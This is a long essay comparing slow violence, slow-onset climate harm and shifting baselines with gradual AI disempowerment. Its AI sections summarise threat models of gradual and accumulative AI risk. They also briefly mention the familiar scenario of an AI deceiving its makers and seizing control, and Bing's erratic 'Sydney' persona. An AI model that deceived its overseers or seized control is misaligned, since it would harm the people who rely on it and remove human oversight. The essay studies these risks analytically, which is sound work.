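# Slow violence and slow-onset climate harm as precedents for communicating gradual AI erosion

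## Slow violence, slow-onset climate harm and gradual AI disempowerment

Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually, does its damage late and spreads so widely across time and space that people seldom think of it as violence. The literary scholar Rob Nixon developed the idea to describe pollution, deforestation and climate change. UN climate negotiators use the term slow-onset event for damage that accumulates over years, such as sea level rise. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect a similar harm, in which people gradually lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments, with no single moment when anyone could say they had lost it.

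Environmental writers have tried to get the public to notice and act on slow harm since at least 1962, when Rachel Carson alerted a broad readership to the gradual damage done by the pesticide DDT in her book *Silent Spring*. Campaigners and social scientists have since taken up the same problem for climate change. Their results could save people who worry about a gradual loss of control to AI much trial and error. But they could also mislead if the harms differ in important ways, so it helps to define the terms before comparing them.

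### Slow violence and the case of Bhopal

Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, defines slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", whose destruction is delayed and which is "typically not viewed as violence at all". He contrasts it with the usual idea of violence as an event at a definite place and time with an immediate, visible effect. His examples include climate change, drifting toxic chemicals, acidifying oceans and the radioactive residue of wars. The casualties are mostly poor people, whom the media already tend to overlook. In an interview with the Tennessee publication Chapter 16, Nixon said that time can become "a kind of camouflage" for long-term damage to these people. He also notes that the damage often grows exponentially and can feed conflicts as living conditions get worse.

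A single disaster can have a fast part and a slow part. Nixon had made this point about the Indian city of Bhopal in an earlier article, *Neoliberalism, Slow Violence, and the Environmental Picaresque*. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a runaway reaction at Union Carbide's pesticide plant there released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* estimates the release at about 40 tons over some 90 minutes. Bodies lay around the area within hours. This fast part was a familiar kind of violence, or at least catastrophe, with an identifiable date, source and company.

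The slow harm at Bhopal continues, though people remember the disaster almost entirely for its first days. *Slow Violence and the Gas Peedit in Neoliberal India* (Deb, 2021) draws on 60 interviews with victims and activists and describes birth defects, reproductive illness, and chemicals from the abandoned factory that still contaminate soil and groundwater. In January 2025, 337 tonnes of hazardous waste left the site for a disposal facility, which had burned it by June, according to IANS's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026). But on 1 December 2026, four survivors' groups alleged that waste and contamination remain beneath and around the factory (IANS, *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors flag groundwater contamination, say concerns being ignored*, 2026).

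Estimates of how many people Bhopal killed vary widely. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, a review written around the twentieth anniversary, gives a figure of more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure* puts the total at up to 30,000. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods, but even the immediate toll is disputed. The later deaths are harder to count because, according to the comparative assessment, nobody measured people's exposure at the time, no structured programme followed their health afterwards, and many of those exposed fled the city and never came back.

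Nixon finds the same gap in the way nations remember wars. He quotes a 2003 *New York Times* editorial that put the Vietnam War's death toll at no fewer than 1.5 million "during our dozen years there". That phrase leaves out people who survived the war and died later from Agent Orange, the herbicide US forces sprayed. When nobody counts casualties, it is much harder to win compensation for them or pass laws to prevent more.

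### How slow violence differs from structural violence

Nixon's idea is related to an older one, structural violence, which the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung wrote about in 1969. He meant harm that social arrangements cause without any identifiable attacker. For example, if poor people die younger because they cannot pay for treatment, an arrangement that people made and could change has shortened their lives, even though nobody struck them.

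Nixon shares Galtung's wish to widen what counts as violence, and allows that slow violence may include structural violence. But he finds Galtung's theory too static. Galtung compared structural violence to "tranquil waters". Nixon thinks this leaves out time, especially the long interval between a cause and its effects, during which people lose sight of the cause and then forget it.

An unequal health system may do roughly the same harm every year, so a good survey in any one year could reveal it. The dioxins in Agent Orange, by contrast, build up in ducks and fish, pass into the people who eat them, and reach children born decades after the last spraying run. Nixon cites a 2002 study by the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter, who found dioxin in the blood of residents of Bien Hoa at 135 times the level in Hanoi, far to the north of the spraying. Connecting a sick child in Bien Hoa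 to the war requires records from several decades or a comparison with a place that was not sprayed.

### Slow-onset events in climate policy

While Nixon was writing for readers of literature and politics, governments were arriving at a related category by negotiation. Their 2010 conference in Cancun adopted decision 1/CP.16, which set up what PreventionWeb's *Cancun adaptation framework* describes as a framework for adapting to climate change. Paragraph 25 of the decision covers "slow onset events", and UNFCCC's *Slow Onset Events*, a synopsis from the UN climate convention's secretariat, gives the eight kinds of change that the term includes:

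- rising seas
- rising temperatures
- ocean acidification
- the retreat of glaciers, with its related impacts
- salinization, the build-up of salt in soil and water
- degraded land and forests
- lost biodiversity
- desertification

Under the convention, both these and extreme weather can cause "loss and damage", its term for harm from climate change in vulnerable countries.

Comparing a flood with a drought shows why the separate category is useful. A flood arrives within hours or days. Surveyors can map its extent, and officials can inspect the houses it reached once the water has gone down. A drought has no clear first day, because each dry week looks much like the one before, so somebody has to decide how much missing rain counts as a drought. Its effects are also hard to separate from those of other causes. A farmer who sells the herd and moves to the city may have had debts as well.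 Drought is a mild case of slow-onset harm. It is not named on the Cancun list, and it usually ends when the rain returns, whereas the sea will keep rising for longer than any government plans ahead.

The list gave slow damage a place in an official process, which a description alone could not do. The committee that runs the convention's work on loss and damage now has a workstream for it, according to UNFCCC's page on that work. The list therefore made slow damage more legible, meaning easier for people and institutions to recognise, count and respond to. Legibility does not guarantee attention, however. PreventionWeb's *Slow onset climate risks require a strong governance mechanism* still had to argue that these impacts have long-term consequences which nobody should overlook.

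Slow and sudden harm are also not fully separate categories. Bhopal began with a sudden event and turned into a slow one. Climate change could shift from slow to sudden, since continued warming could push parts of the climate system past tipping points, after which change may become abrupt, according to a briefing paper for a UNFCCC regional expert meeting.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

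Most well-known accounts of catastrophe from AI describe a sudden event in which a very capable system deceives its makers and seizes control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could instead permanently lose its influence through ordinary, incremental adoption of AI, even if no AI system plots against anyone and each one does the job it was given.

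Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states today serve human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly and often unjustly. One reason is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other reason, which they think may matter more, is that these systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers, so both have to keep many people alive, educated and reasonably willing. They call this second kind of support implicit, and say it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

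AI could remove the need for human staff and judgment. If machines do most work better or more cheaply, a firm that insists on them loses business to firms that do not, and a state that insists on them falls behind its rivals. Each decision to hand over a task can make sense for whoever makes it, and together these decisions can lead to an outcome that nobody chose.

Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and that pay for labour has taken about 60% of output for over a century. People can influence what the economy produces mainly because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If wages shrink, so does that influence, and strikes lose force when employers have a substitute ready. This erosion can begin before the technology arrives. People who expect a machine to take over a skill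 have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to teach it, so the machine is more necessary when it comes.

For the state, the nearest thing to evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue more than on taxing its citizens. Political scientists have long argued that such governments have less need to listen to their people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a government living on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It would also depend less on police and soldiers who might refuse an order, because automated systems could take over much of their work.

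Culture is the least obvious case. Until now, every idea has needed human minds to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. The limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch. The authors give a small early example, "Sydney", an erratic persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The authors grant that it did little harm.

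Voters could use the state to protect workers, for instance, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another carries no bias towards human interests. Tobacco companies spent decades using their economic power to win favourable policy and attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

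The hypothesis has a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure food, land or energy in an economy that has no use for them, and could even die out. The milder outcome is harder to communicate as a risk because economic growth is expected to hide the shift, and people may not feel worse off while it happens.

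Some steps of the argument have more support than others. It is a well-established idea in the study of states that institutions depend on people and that this dependence gives people leverage. The claim that people would lose this leverage if institutions stopped depending on them is an extrapolation from partial cases, since even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials. The claim that the loss would be irreversible extrapolates further. Kulveit and colleagues present the scenario as a risk and believe intervention is still possible. Critics such as Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reply that the scenario leaves out how people would resist.

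### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could create an existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, the threat is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

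She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. For years, AI has worsened manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations, which have weakened societies. Then a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. More resilient societies might have recovered from the attack.

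*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a related model of interacting harms. Bales's stated aim is to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to explore, not that it is inevitable. The accumulative hypothesis calls for the same caution, because the scenario illustrates how things could go wrong without showing how likely that is.

Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues often appear together as "gradual" scenarios, but they end differently. Kasirzadeh's ends in a dramatic event that could be shown on film. Gradual disempowerment could reach its end without one, while elections are still held and shops stay full. It is structural in Galtung's sense because it has no attacker, and it happens gradually, like Nixon's slow violence. It is less clear that it is violence at all, at least in the version where everyone stays comfortable.

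### What might carry over

Gradual disempowerment is the broadest form of gradual AI erosion, which also includes slow losses of skills and rights. For all of these forms, the question is which findings about making slow harm legible still hold when people are losing influence. A photographer can record a glacier's changing length from the same spot every summer, but human influence has no agreed unit of measurement. Kulveit and colleagues propose proxies such as the share of economic output that comes from AI, the share of popular culture that people make, and the complexity of new laws. They concede that many of the systems involved have no external reference point to measure against.

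How well the precedent carries over to AI depends on why people neglect slow harm, and there are three competing views. The first, which owes most to Nixon, is that slow harm lacks the stories and images that would make people care about it. The second is that people judge the present against the recent past, so their sense of what is normal shifts with the change and they stop noticing it. The third is that people often see the harm well enough but do not act, because it feels distant or because they doubt that acting together would change anything.

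## The view that slow harm lacks stories and images

Nixon thinks people neglect slow harm largely because it makes a poor story. It has no central scene, its victims fall ill in different years and places, and whoever caused it has often moved on by then. If he is right, better stories and images should help people notice slow harm and act on it.

### Why news and politics favour sudden harm

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon first criticises the media. He argues that news organisations chase sudden disasters because burning towers and tsunamis hold an audience in a way that thirty years of toxic build-up cannot. He thinks the attacks of 11 September 2001 made this worse in the United States, because they led Americans to picture a violent threat as an explosion. In his view, efforts to rally the public against climate change lost years as a result.

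Politicians have their own reasons to wait. Suppose a mayor with four years in office can spend the same money on clearing up after a flood or on replacing lead pipes. Residents will be grateful for the clean-up before the next election. The new pipes will spare some children harm that would have appeared years later, and nobody will be able to say which children. Nixon finds that many politicians and voters treat environmental action as "critical yet not urgent" and drop it when money gets tight. He told Social Text (2011) that the damage keeps compounding while they wait.

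Polluters can profit from the delay. Nixon said in the same interview that they can "build forgetfulness into their economic strategy", because few people will connect an illness with something a company did decades earlier. Scientists also seldom study poor communities for long. Without measurements, residents have little to show a reporter or a court, and a company can pay for research that casts doubt on their complaints.

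I'd be selling Nixon short to call this a complaint about short attention spans.

The pressures he describes reinforce one another. When nobody measures a harm, reporters have little to report. Without coverage, politicians have little reason to act, and without a law or an inquiry, nobody starts measuring the harm. A good story could interrupt this loop at any point, which is the strongest reason to take his remedy seriously.

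### Perceiving, fearing and stopping a threat

Nixon calls what people need "apprehension", a word that can mean perceiving something, arresting a suspect, or feeling dread. He wants all three meanings, because people have to perceive a threat and feel it before they will stop it.

Knowing about a harm, fearing it and being able to act on it don't always go together. A toxicologist may know what is in a river and feel little about it, while a family downstream dreads the water but can't prove anything. A town may both know about the pollution and fear it, but have no lawyer. Nixon claims that writers can help most with perception and feeling, when a threat is too distant, too small or too slow for anyone to observe directly, and he hopes that action will follow.

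Nixon also has doubts about relying on sight. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold wrote that "we can be ethical only toward what we can see", and Nixon asks what this means for people whose injuries nobody can see. Part of his answer concerns who counts as a witness. In domestic abuse, a broken nose is more visible evidence than months of withheld food or medical care. Some harm stays hidden because people in authority do not believe those who report it. A better image may not solve that problem, and the geographer Thom Davies argues that people who live with pollution often see it well enough.

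### How writers have given slow harm a shape

Rachel Carson had to describe deaths that involved no direct attack. A pesticide can become more concentrated at each step from water to plankton to fish to bird, so the bird that dies may be a long way from the sprayed field. Carson called this "death by indirection". The phrase links the death to its cause, so responsibility stays with whoever sprayed. Nixon also credits her with changing the time frame of American fear. In *Silent Spring*, published just weeks before the Cuban Missile Crisis, she asked a public afraid of sudden war to worry also about the aerosol can on the kitchen shelf, a threat readers could do something about.

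A more common way to get people to think further ahead is to ask what world our grandchildren will inherit. Nixon told Social Text that he distrusts this appeal because it limits concern to our own families. Rich countries pass much of their damage to other people's grandchildren, in places their own voters never visit.

In Nieman Storyboard's *Slow violence and environmental storytelling*, Nixon praises two documentaries that solve the problem differently. Josh Fox's *Gasland* (2010) is about fracking, which releases gas from shale by pumping in water and chemicals at high pressure. Fox visits households near gas wells and repeatedly shows someone holding a lighter to the kitchen tap and the water catching fire. This compresses years of contamination into a few seconds, and Nixon calls it "an emotional shortcut through an incremental calamity".

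Jennifer Redfearn's documentary *Sun Come Up* presents slow harm through one person's story. The Carteret Islanders of the South Pacific are losing their home to the sea, which is rising too slowly to film. Redfearn follows an islander who travels to neighbouring islands to try to buy land for his people. Viewers can identify with him and want to know whether he will succeed. A plot like this shows the islander taking action, but it can easily leave out the people whose emissions raised the sea.

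In her memoir *Unbowed*, Wangari Maathai, who co-founded Kenya's Green Belt Movement and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2004, compares soil erosion to losing territory to an invading enemy. Rivers wash thousands of tons of Kenyan topsoil into lakes and the ocean every rainy season. Maathai points out that a country under invasion would mobilise its army, but Kenya's government had treated erosion as something that simply happened. As Nixon puts it, "The violence occurred in the passive voice". The comparison makes erosion seem as urgent as war, though it is vague about who the enemy is. Nixon lists climate change, the government's destruction of forests and the desperation of poor farmers among the causes.

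Maathai's movement also gave people a way to respond. She and a few other women planted seven trees on Earth Day in 1977, and by 2004 the movement had employed 100,000 women to plant 30 million. Nixon argues that planting gave journalists and political opponents of the regime something to gather around. In 1998 the government was clearing the Karura Forest near Nairobi and selling the land cheaply to ministers and other allies. When Maathai and her followers arrived with oak saplings, guards attacked them with machetes, clubs and whips, and wounded her in the head. The confrontation gave deforestation a date, a place and visible attackers, but only after years of patient work by the women.

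A writer can sometimes make a process seem faster or slower by changing what a word means. In *The Swiftness of Glaciers*, published in Edge Effects, Nixon recalls that his supervisor complained in 1988 that his dissertation was proceeding "at a glacial pace". He suggests that a student today might take this as a warning about writing too fast. A glacier that loses in decades the ice it gained over thousands of years is shrinking quickly for a glacier, even though a visitor who spends an hour beside it will see almost no movement. Using "glacial" to mean fast encourages people to judge the loss on the longer timescale.

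Nixon's last device is to treat a war's death toll as unfinished after the fighting ends. He has a practical reason to do this with Agent Orange, because an Institute of Medicine committee has linked seventeen medical conditions to the herbicide and was still finding new evidence in 2009. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, he makes the same point about the 1991 Gulf War through two people who travelled the road from Kuwait towards Basra in the same week, just after American aircraft had destroyed retreating Iraqi convoys there. The journalist Michael Kelly looked at the bodies and saw the end of a short war. Carol Picou, an army nurse, climbed in and out of burnt tanks to treat the injured and retrieve the dead, and became ill within days of leaving. Tests three years later found dangerously high levels of uranium in her urine, which Nixon connects to the depleted uranium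 in American munitions. The army discharged her in 1996 and classed her illness as unrelated to combat, which cost her a wounded soldier's pension.

Ending the story later changes who counts as a casualty, but it cannot establish what made each person ill. Nixon reports that 40 of the 150 members of Picou's unit who worked on the road were seriously ill by 1996 and six had died, while the 150 who stayed behind remained healthy. But the two groups may also have differed in exposure to smoke, fuel and other chemicals, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of uranium.

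### Whether the novel can handle climate change

The Indian novelist Amitav Ghosh thinks the form of the realist novel makes climate change hard to depict. According to Full Stop's summary of his argument in *The Great Derangement* (2016), contemporary fiction depends on intimate, plausible stories about characters, while climate change produces vast, erratic and often implausible events.

Ghosh's worry is partly the opposite of Nixon's. Nixon thinks too little happens at any one moment to make a scene. Ghosh thinks that when something does happen, such as a freak storm, it may be too improbable for a realist novel. A novelist could face both problems in the same book if nothing seems to change for decades and then a disaster happens that looks contrived.

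Full Stop's reviewer answers Ghosh with a work of nonfiction, *On Time and Water* by the Icelandic writer Andri Snær Magnason. The book combines mythology, science and family history, according to Grist's *The new vocabulary of climate change was written in Icelandic*, and it topped Iceland's bestseller list in 2019. Family history suits slow change because it can cover a century while staying with people the reader knows. Magnason's success suggests that writers can get around the problem Ghosh sees in novels, though it does not refute his claim about them. Nixon also looks beyond the novel. He told Social Text that he never meant to limit himself to it, and that he expects essays, memoirs and short pieces mixing words with images to matter increasingly.

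Some stories of slow change exist. *Our Ice Age*, a Duke University dissertation, finds a gradual narrative of climate change in James Croll's *Climate and Time*, an 1875 work of ice-age geology. It is more defensible to say that such stories have rarely reached or moved a large public than that none exist.

### Where the gas in *Gasland* came from

A striking image can also mislead people. Regulators and scientists have investigated where the gas in burning taps came from, and the source differs from one tap to another.

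Methane in groundwater can be biogenic or thermogenic. Microbes make biogenic methane when they break down organic matter, often near the surface. Heat and pressure deep underground make thermogenic methane, the gas drillers want. Laboratories can usually tell the two apart by their isotopes and by the heavier gases, such as propane, that accompany thermogenic methane.

*Gasland* features three landowners in Weld County, Colorado. The state regulator, the Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, found a mixture of biogenic and thermogenic methane in Aimee Ellsworth's water, partly because of oil and gas development. But it found only biogenic methane in the wells of Mike Markham and Renee McClure, and concluded that this methane was unrelated to drilling.

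In *Affirming Gasland*, Fox (2010) replied that the type of gas does not show how it reached the tap. Anthony Ingraffea, an engineer at Cornell University, told him that drilling can puncture shallow pockets of biogenic gas or open previously blocked paths. The commission answered that Ingraffea had not shown that this happened at either water well. Both wells draw on an aquifer that contains coal, and a state publication had reported "troublesome amounts" of methane there in 1976. Most of the nearby gas wells dated from 1991 or 2002, years before the complaints. Fox is right that the commission did not trace the gas's path, but the geology and timing make a natural source much more likely for those two taps.

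The evidence against the driller is much stronger in Dimock, Pennsylvania, where a resident's water well exploded on New Year's Day 2009. WHYY's *‘Gasland’ driller will pay millions for new water system in Dimock* reports that state and federal analyses linked the methane to drilling by Cabot Oil & Gas, and that investigators found poorly built gas wells. In November 2022 Cabot's successor, Coterra, pleaded no contest to criminal charges and agreed to pay $16.29 million for a public water system. WHYY reports that the plea covered all 15 charges, whereas The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gas driller pleads no contest to polluting town’s water* (2022) describes a plea to one misdemeanour, in which the company accepted criminal responsibility without admitting guilt.

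Scientists have disagreed about the source of methane in the wider region's groundwater. Molofsky, Connor and colleagues (2013), whose team included Cabot staff, tested 1,701 water wells for *Evaluation of Methane Sources in Groundwater in Northeastern Pennsylvania*. They found methane almost everywhere, with more in valleys than on high ground, and concluded that it could be explained without gas rising through fractures from the Marcellus shale. However, the gas in Dimock's water resembled gas from the space around the pipes of local gas wells, which is consistent with a leak up a badly sealed well. *Increased stray gas abundance in a subset of drinking water wells* reports that distance to gas wells was the most significant factor in methane levels, and that some homes within a kilometre of a gas well had contaminated water.

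Better records would have settled much of this dispute. Fox wrote that tests before drilling had found no significant gas in Dimock's water. But WHYY reports that residents had no baseline tests, and prosecutors said Cabot had not checked its own pre-drilling samples for methane.

Even where drilling was to blame, fracking often was not. The Colorado commission traced one gas seep shown in the film to a well that the operator had not cemented properly. A later study in northern Colorado traced 11 cases of contaminated water to oil and gas wells, all older wells whose casings were too shallow by current standards, and attributed none to fracking, according to Insurance Journal's *Methane in Northern Colorado Water Not Always from Oil Wells* (2016). Fox objects that the industry defines fracking as the moment the rock splits so that it can deny responsibility for the rest of the process. He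 has a fair point about blame, but the remedy depends on which part of the process failed. Stricter rules for cement and casing would address a leaking well, while a ban on fracking alone might leave old wells leaking.

The burning tap also represents a different danger from the long-term contamination and chronic illness that Nixon uses it to illustrate. A flame shows that the water contains methane, which can explode, but it is not evidence of toxic chemicals or disease. Anyone looking for a single image of people losing influence to AI could make the same mistake by choosing a vivid incident with a different cause.

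WHYY credits the film with putting Dimock in the national spotlight, so the image did draw attention. But twelve years later residents were still waiting for a permanent supply of clean water, and the Inquirer found that the criminal case had not slowed Coterra's business. Stopping the harm took far longer than getting many people to perceive it and feel strongly about it.

### Which of Nixon's claims could be tested

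Nixon relies mostly on close readings and case studies, which can explain how a literary device works but not how often it succeeds. He also has reason to choose writers who found an audience, so he may have missed others who used the same devices and reached nobody.

Several of Nixon's claims could be tested. Researchers could compare news coverage per death for sudden and slow disasters in places of similar wealth. If slow harm to rich people receives plenty of coverage, the status of the victims may matter more than the speed of the harm. They could test his claim about elections by checking whether politicians who cannot stand again spend more on prevention than those who can. Polls from before and after September 2001, in the United States and elsewhere, could help show whether the attacks reduced concern about climate change. If counting casualties matters as much as Nixon thinks, contaminated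 towns that keep a register of exposed residents should win compensation more often than similar towns that do not.

The storytelling devices are the easiest to test. An experimenter could show some people the burning tap, others a chart of the same contamination and a third group nothing, then ask weeks later what they believe, how worried they are and what they have done. The experimenter could also ask where they think the gas came from, since an image could increase concern while making people less accurate. Researchers have begun to study similar questions in experiments on climate fiction. If people who saw the tap understand the harm and worry about it, but do no more than people who saw nothing, a lack of images is probably not the main obstacle.

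## The view that people stop noticing gradual change

Even a good image of slow harm may fail if people get used to what it shows. The second view is that people neglect slow harm because their sense of what is normal changes along with the damage, which researchers call a shifting baseline.

### Shifting baselines in fisheries

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this idea "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural state and measured decline from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and did the same. If a stock falls by 30% during each career, every scientist reports a loss of 30%, but after four careers only 24% of the original stock is left.

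Pauly (2016), in *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, a talk to a symposium in New Zealand, illustrated this with photographs of trophy catches at Key West, Florida, from 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The fish shrink from one picture to the next, but the anglers look just as pleased. His caption for the 1980s reads, "They are still happy and proud". An angler in 2007 was probably comparing the catch with other recent ones, and by that standard it was good. The loss becomes obvious only when someone compares the three photographs.

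Written records can serve the same purpose if they are accurate. In the same talk, Pauly pointed out that world fish catches had been declining since the late 1980s, and that over-reporting by China had long hidden the decline.

Researchers have since looked for shifting baselines beyond fisheries. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that asked people of different ages about their environment. In 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear difference by age, older people considered a better environment normal or perceived more decline. The pattern was strongest for fish and other natural resources, at 22 of 23 measures, and weaker for climate, at 24 of 31.

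Soga and Gaston set aside 13 measures with unclear or conflicting results, 11 of them about climate. Including those 11 lowers the climate figure further, with older people holding the higher baseline in 24 of 42 measures, or 57%. The review also counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in similar work, who have more reason than most people to watch the water and the weather.

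A difference between age groups cannot show who is mistaken, because older people may be idealising their youth. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, therefore compared people's perceptions with official records in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in China. They distinguish four ways of getting environmental change wrong:

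- generational amnesia, when older people do not pass on what they experienced
- personal amnesia, when people forget that conditions were once different
- change blindness, when people fail to detect a change at all
- memory illusion, when people remember a past that did not happen

Harbin is a useful test because its environment got worse and then better. The number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. People can miss a recovery as easily as a decline, which may weaken their support for continuing it. In a survey of 1,018 people, Gao and colleagues found that direct contact with nature mostly did not give people an accurate picture, so living beside a slow change is evidently not enough to make people aware of it. Those who took an interest in local nature or spent longer on each visit tended to have a more accurate picture.

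### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Pauly's baseline moves when one generation replaces another, which takes decades. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate*, found a much faster shift. They analysed 2.18 billion posts that 12.8 million Twitter users in the continental United States sent between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts containing weather words for each county and week, and used the count as a measure of how remarkable people found the weather.

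The method relies on the country having warmed unevenly. One county's Marches may have become much warmer since the 1980s while its Septembers hardly changed, and the next county may show the reverse. Moore and colleagues measured how far each week's temperature was from the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. They could then compare weeks that were equally far from that average in places where such weeks were new and in places where they had become common. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, season and lasting differences between counties.

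People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year, but this effect faded as the same weather recurred. In the cold part of the year, a week 3°C colder than the old average stopped attracting extra posts after about five years of similar cold. Interest in unusually hot and humid weeks faded faster, although those estimates are less precise. The pattern of fading suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

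This could be good news. Perhaps people had bought warmer coats or air conditioners, and stopped mentioning the temperature because it no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, using two standard methods for rating positive and negative language. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and they still did so after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on conditions that continued to make them feel worse. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies. (Real frogs jump out.)

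### Why the felt change stays small

A moving baseline can hide much of a gradual change. Suppose the temperature rises by r degrees a year, and people compare each year with the one L years before it. After t years the temperature has risen by r × t, but it had already risen by r × (t − L) by the year they are comparing with. The change they feel is the difference, r × L, which is the same however long the warming has been going on.

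If the temperature rises by 0.04°C a year and people's baseline lags five years behind, they feel a change of 0.2°C. After 80 years the temperature has risen by 3.2°C, but they still feel a change of only 0.2°C. The five-year lag is the midpoint of the two-to-eight-year window, but Moore and colleagues found that the more recent years in that window count for more, so the true lag may be shorter and the felt change smaller.

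Ordinary variation can easily hide a change of 0.2°C, because some years are warm and others cool for reasons unrelated to the trend. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate model runs of a high-emissions future and found that about 26% of years would fall below the baseline and seem cool. If years are on average 0.2°C warmer than their baseline, the gap needs a standard deviation of only 0.31°C to produce that percentage. This value is inferred from their result, so it does not independently confirm it. Against a fixed baseline, 3.2°C of warming is about ten times that standard deviation, and practically no year would seem cool.

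The felt change does grow if warming accelerates, because it depends on the current rate. Suppose the rate starts at 0.04°C a year and increases by 0.001°C every year. After 40 years the rate has doubled to 0.08°C a year, and the felt change has nearly doubled, to just under 0.4°C. People with a moving baseline can therefore tell when change speeds up, but not how much has changed in total.

If the warming stopped after 80 years, people's baseline would catch up within another eight, and a climate 3.2°C hotter than the original would feel ordinary. If the same 3.2°C arrived in a single year, they would at first feel all of it, sixteen times what they feel during steady warming. This is a second reason, besides Nixon's point about what makes a good story, why sudden harm would get more attention than slow harm of the same size.

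### Talk, belief and memory

Moore and colleagues measured what people talked about, which is only a rough guide to what they believed. Someone who no longer posts about hot summers may still know that summers used to be cooler. News coverage could also affect the results, because although media organisations sent less than 5% of the posts, editors may influence which weather everyone else discusses. The findings apply to average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

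Moore and colleagues made a first attempt to connect their measure to belief. More people in a county believed in climate change when recent temperatures there were high relative to the shifting baseline, even after the team controlled for how much the county had warmed since the 1980s. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across counties, and they say the link needs more study. People also learn about climate change from scientists, schools and the news, which don't have to use a five-year baseline.

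The findings on age are also hard to reconcile with the findings on Twitter. If everyone's baseline came from the past two to eight years, a fisher of 70 and a fisher of 25 in the same harbour would share it, and Soga and Gaston would have found no difference between age groups. The difference they found suggests that many people keep older memories and can report them when a researcher asks. In daily life, they may compare a warm afternoon only with recent ones when deciding whether it is worth mentioning.

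If that is right, shifting baselines are less of an obstacle than the r × L calculation implies, at least while people who remember the earlier conditions are alive. Communicators would need to prompt those people's memories and pass them on to the young, which is easier than persuading people of a change they don't remember.

Residents of Princeton, New Jersey, used to skate on Lake Carnegie every winter, but the ice is now rarely thick enough. Grace Liu, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, reconstructed the lake's history by interviewing long-term residents and searching newspaper archives. When the university's alumni magazine featured her research, readers filled the comments with memories of moonlit skating and hot chocolate. Liu told Grist that people had certainly noticed they could get onto the ice less often, but had not necessarily connected this with climate change.

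### The frozen lake experiments

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) went on to test whether climate change is more noticeable in yes/no data, such as whether a lake froze, than in continuous data, such as average temperature. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake. Half saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. According to the team's own account, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the two sets of data had matching correlation values, so neither chart contained a stronger trend.

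Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town. Across 799 people, the lake chart raised the rating by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a modest to medium effect. If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who saw the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives average ratings of 7.5 out of 10 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature chart, though its participant counts differ somewhat from the abstract's. With real records from five lakes in the Northern Hemisphere, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7.

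The lake chart also led people to think the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. Grist reports that the effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperature data, so failure to spot the slope does not fully explain it.

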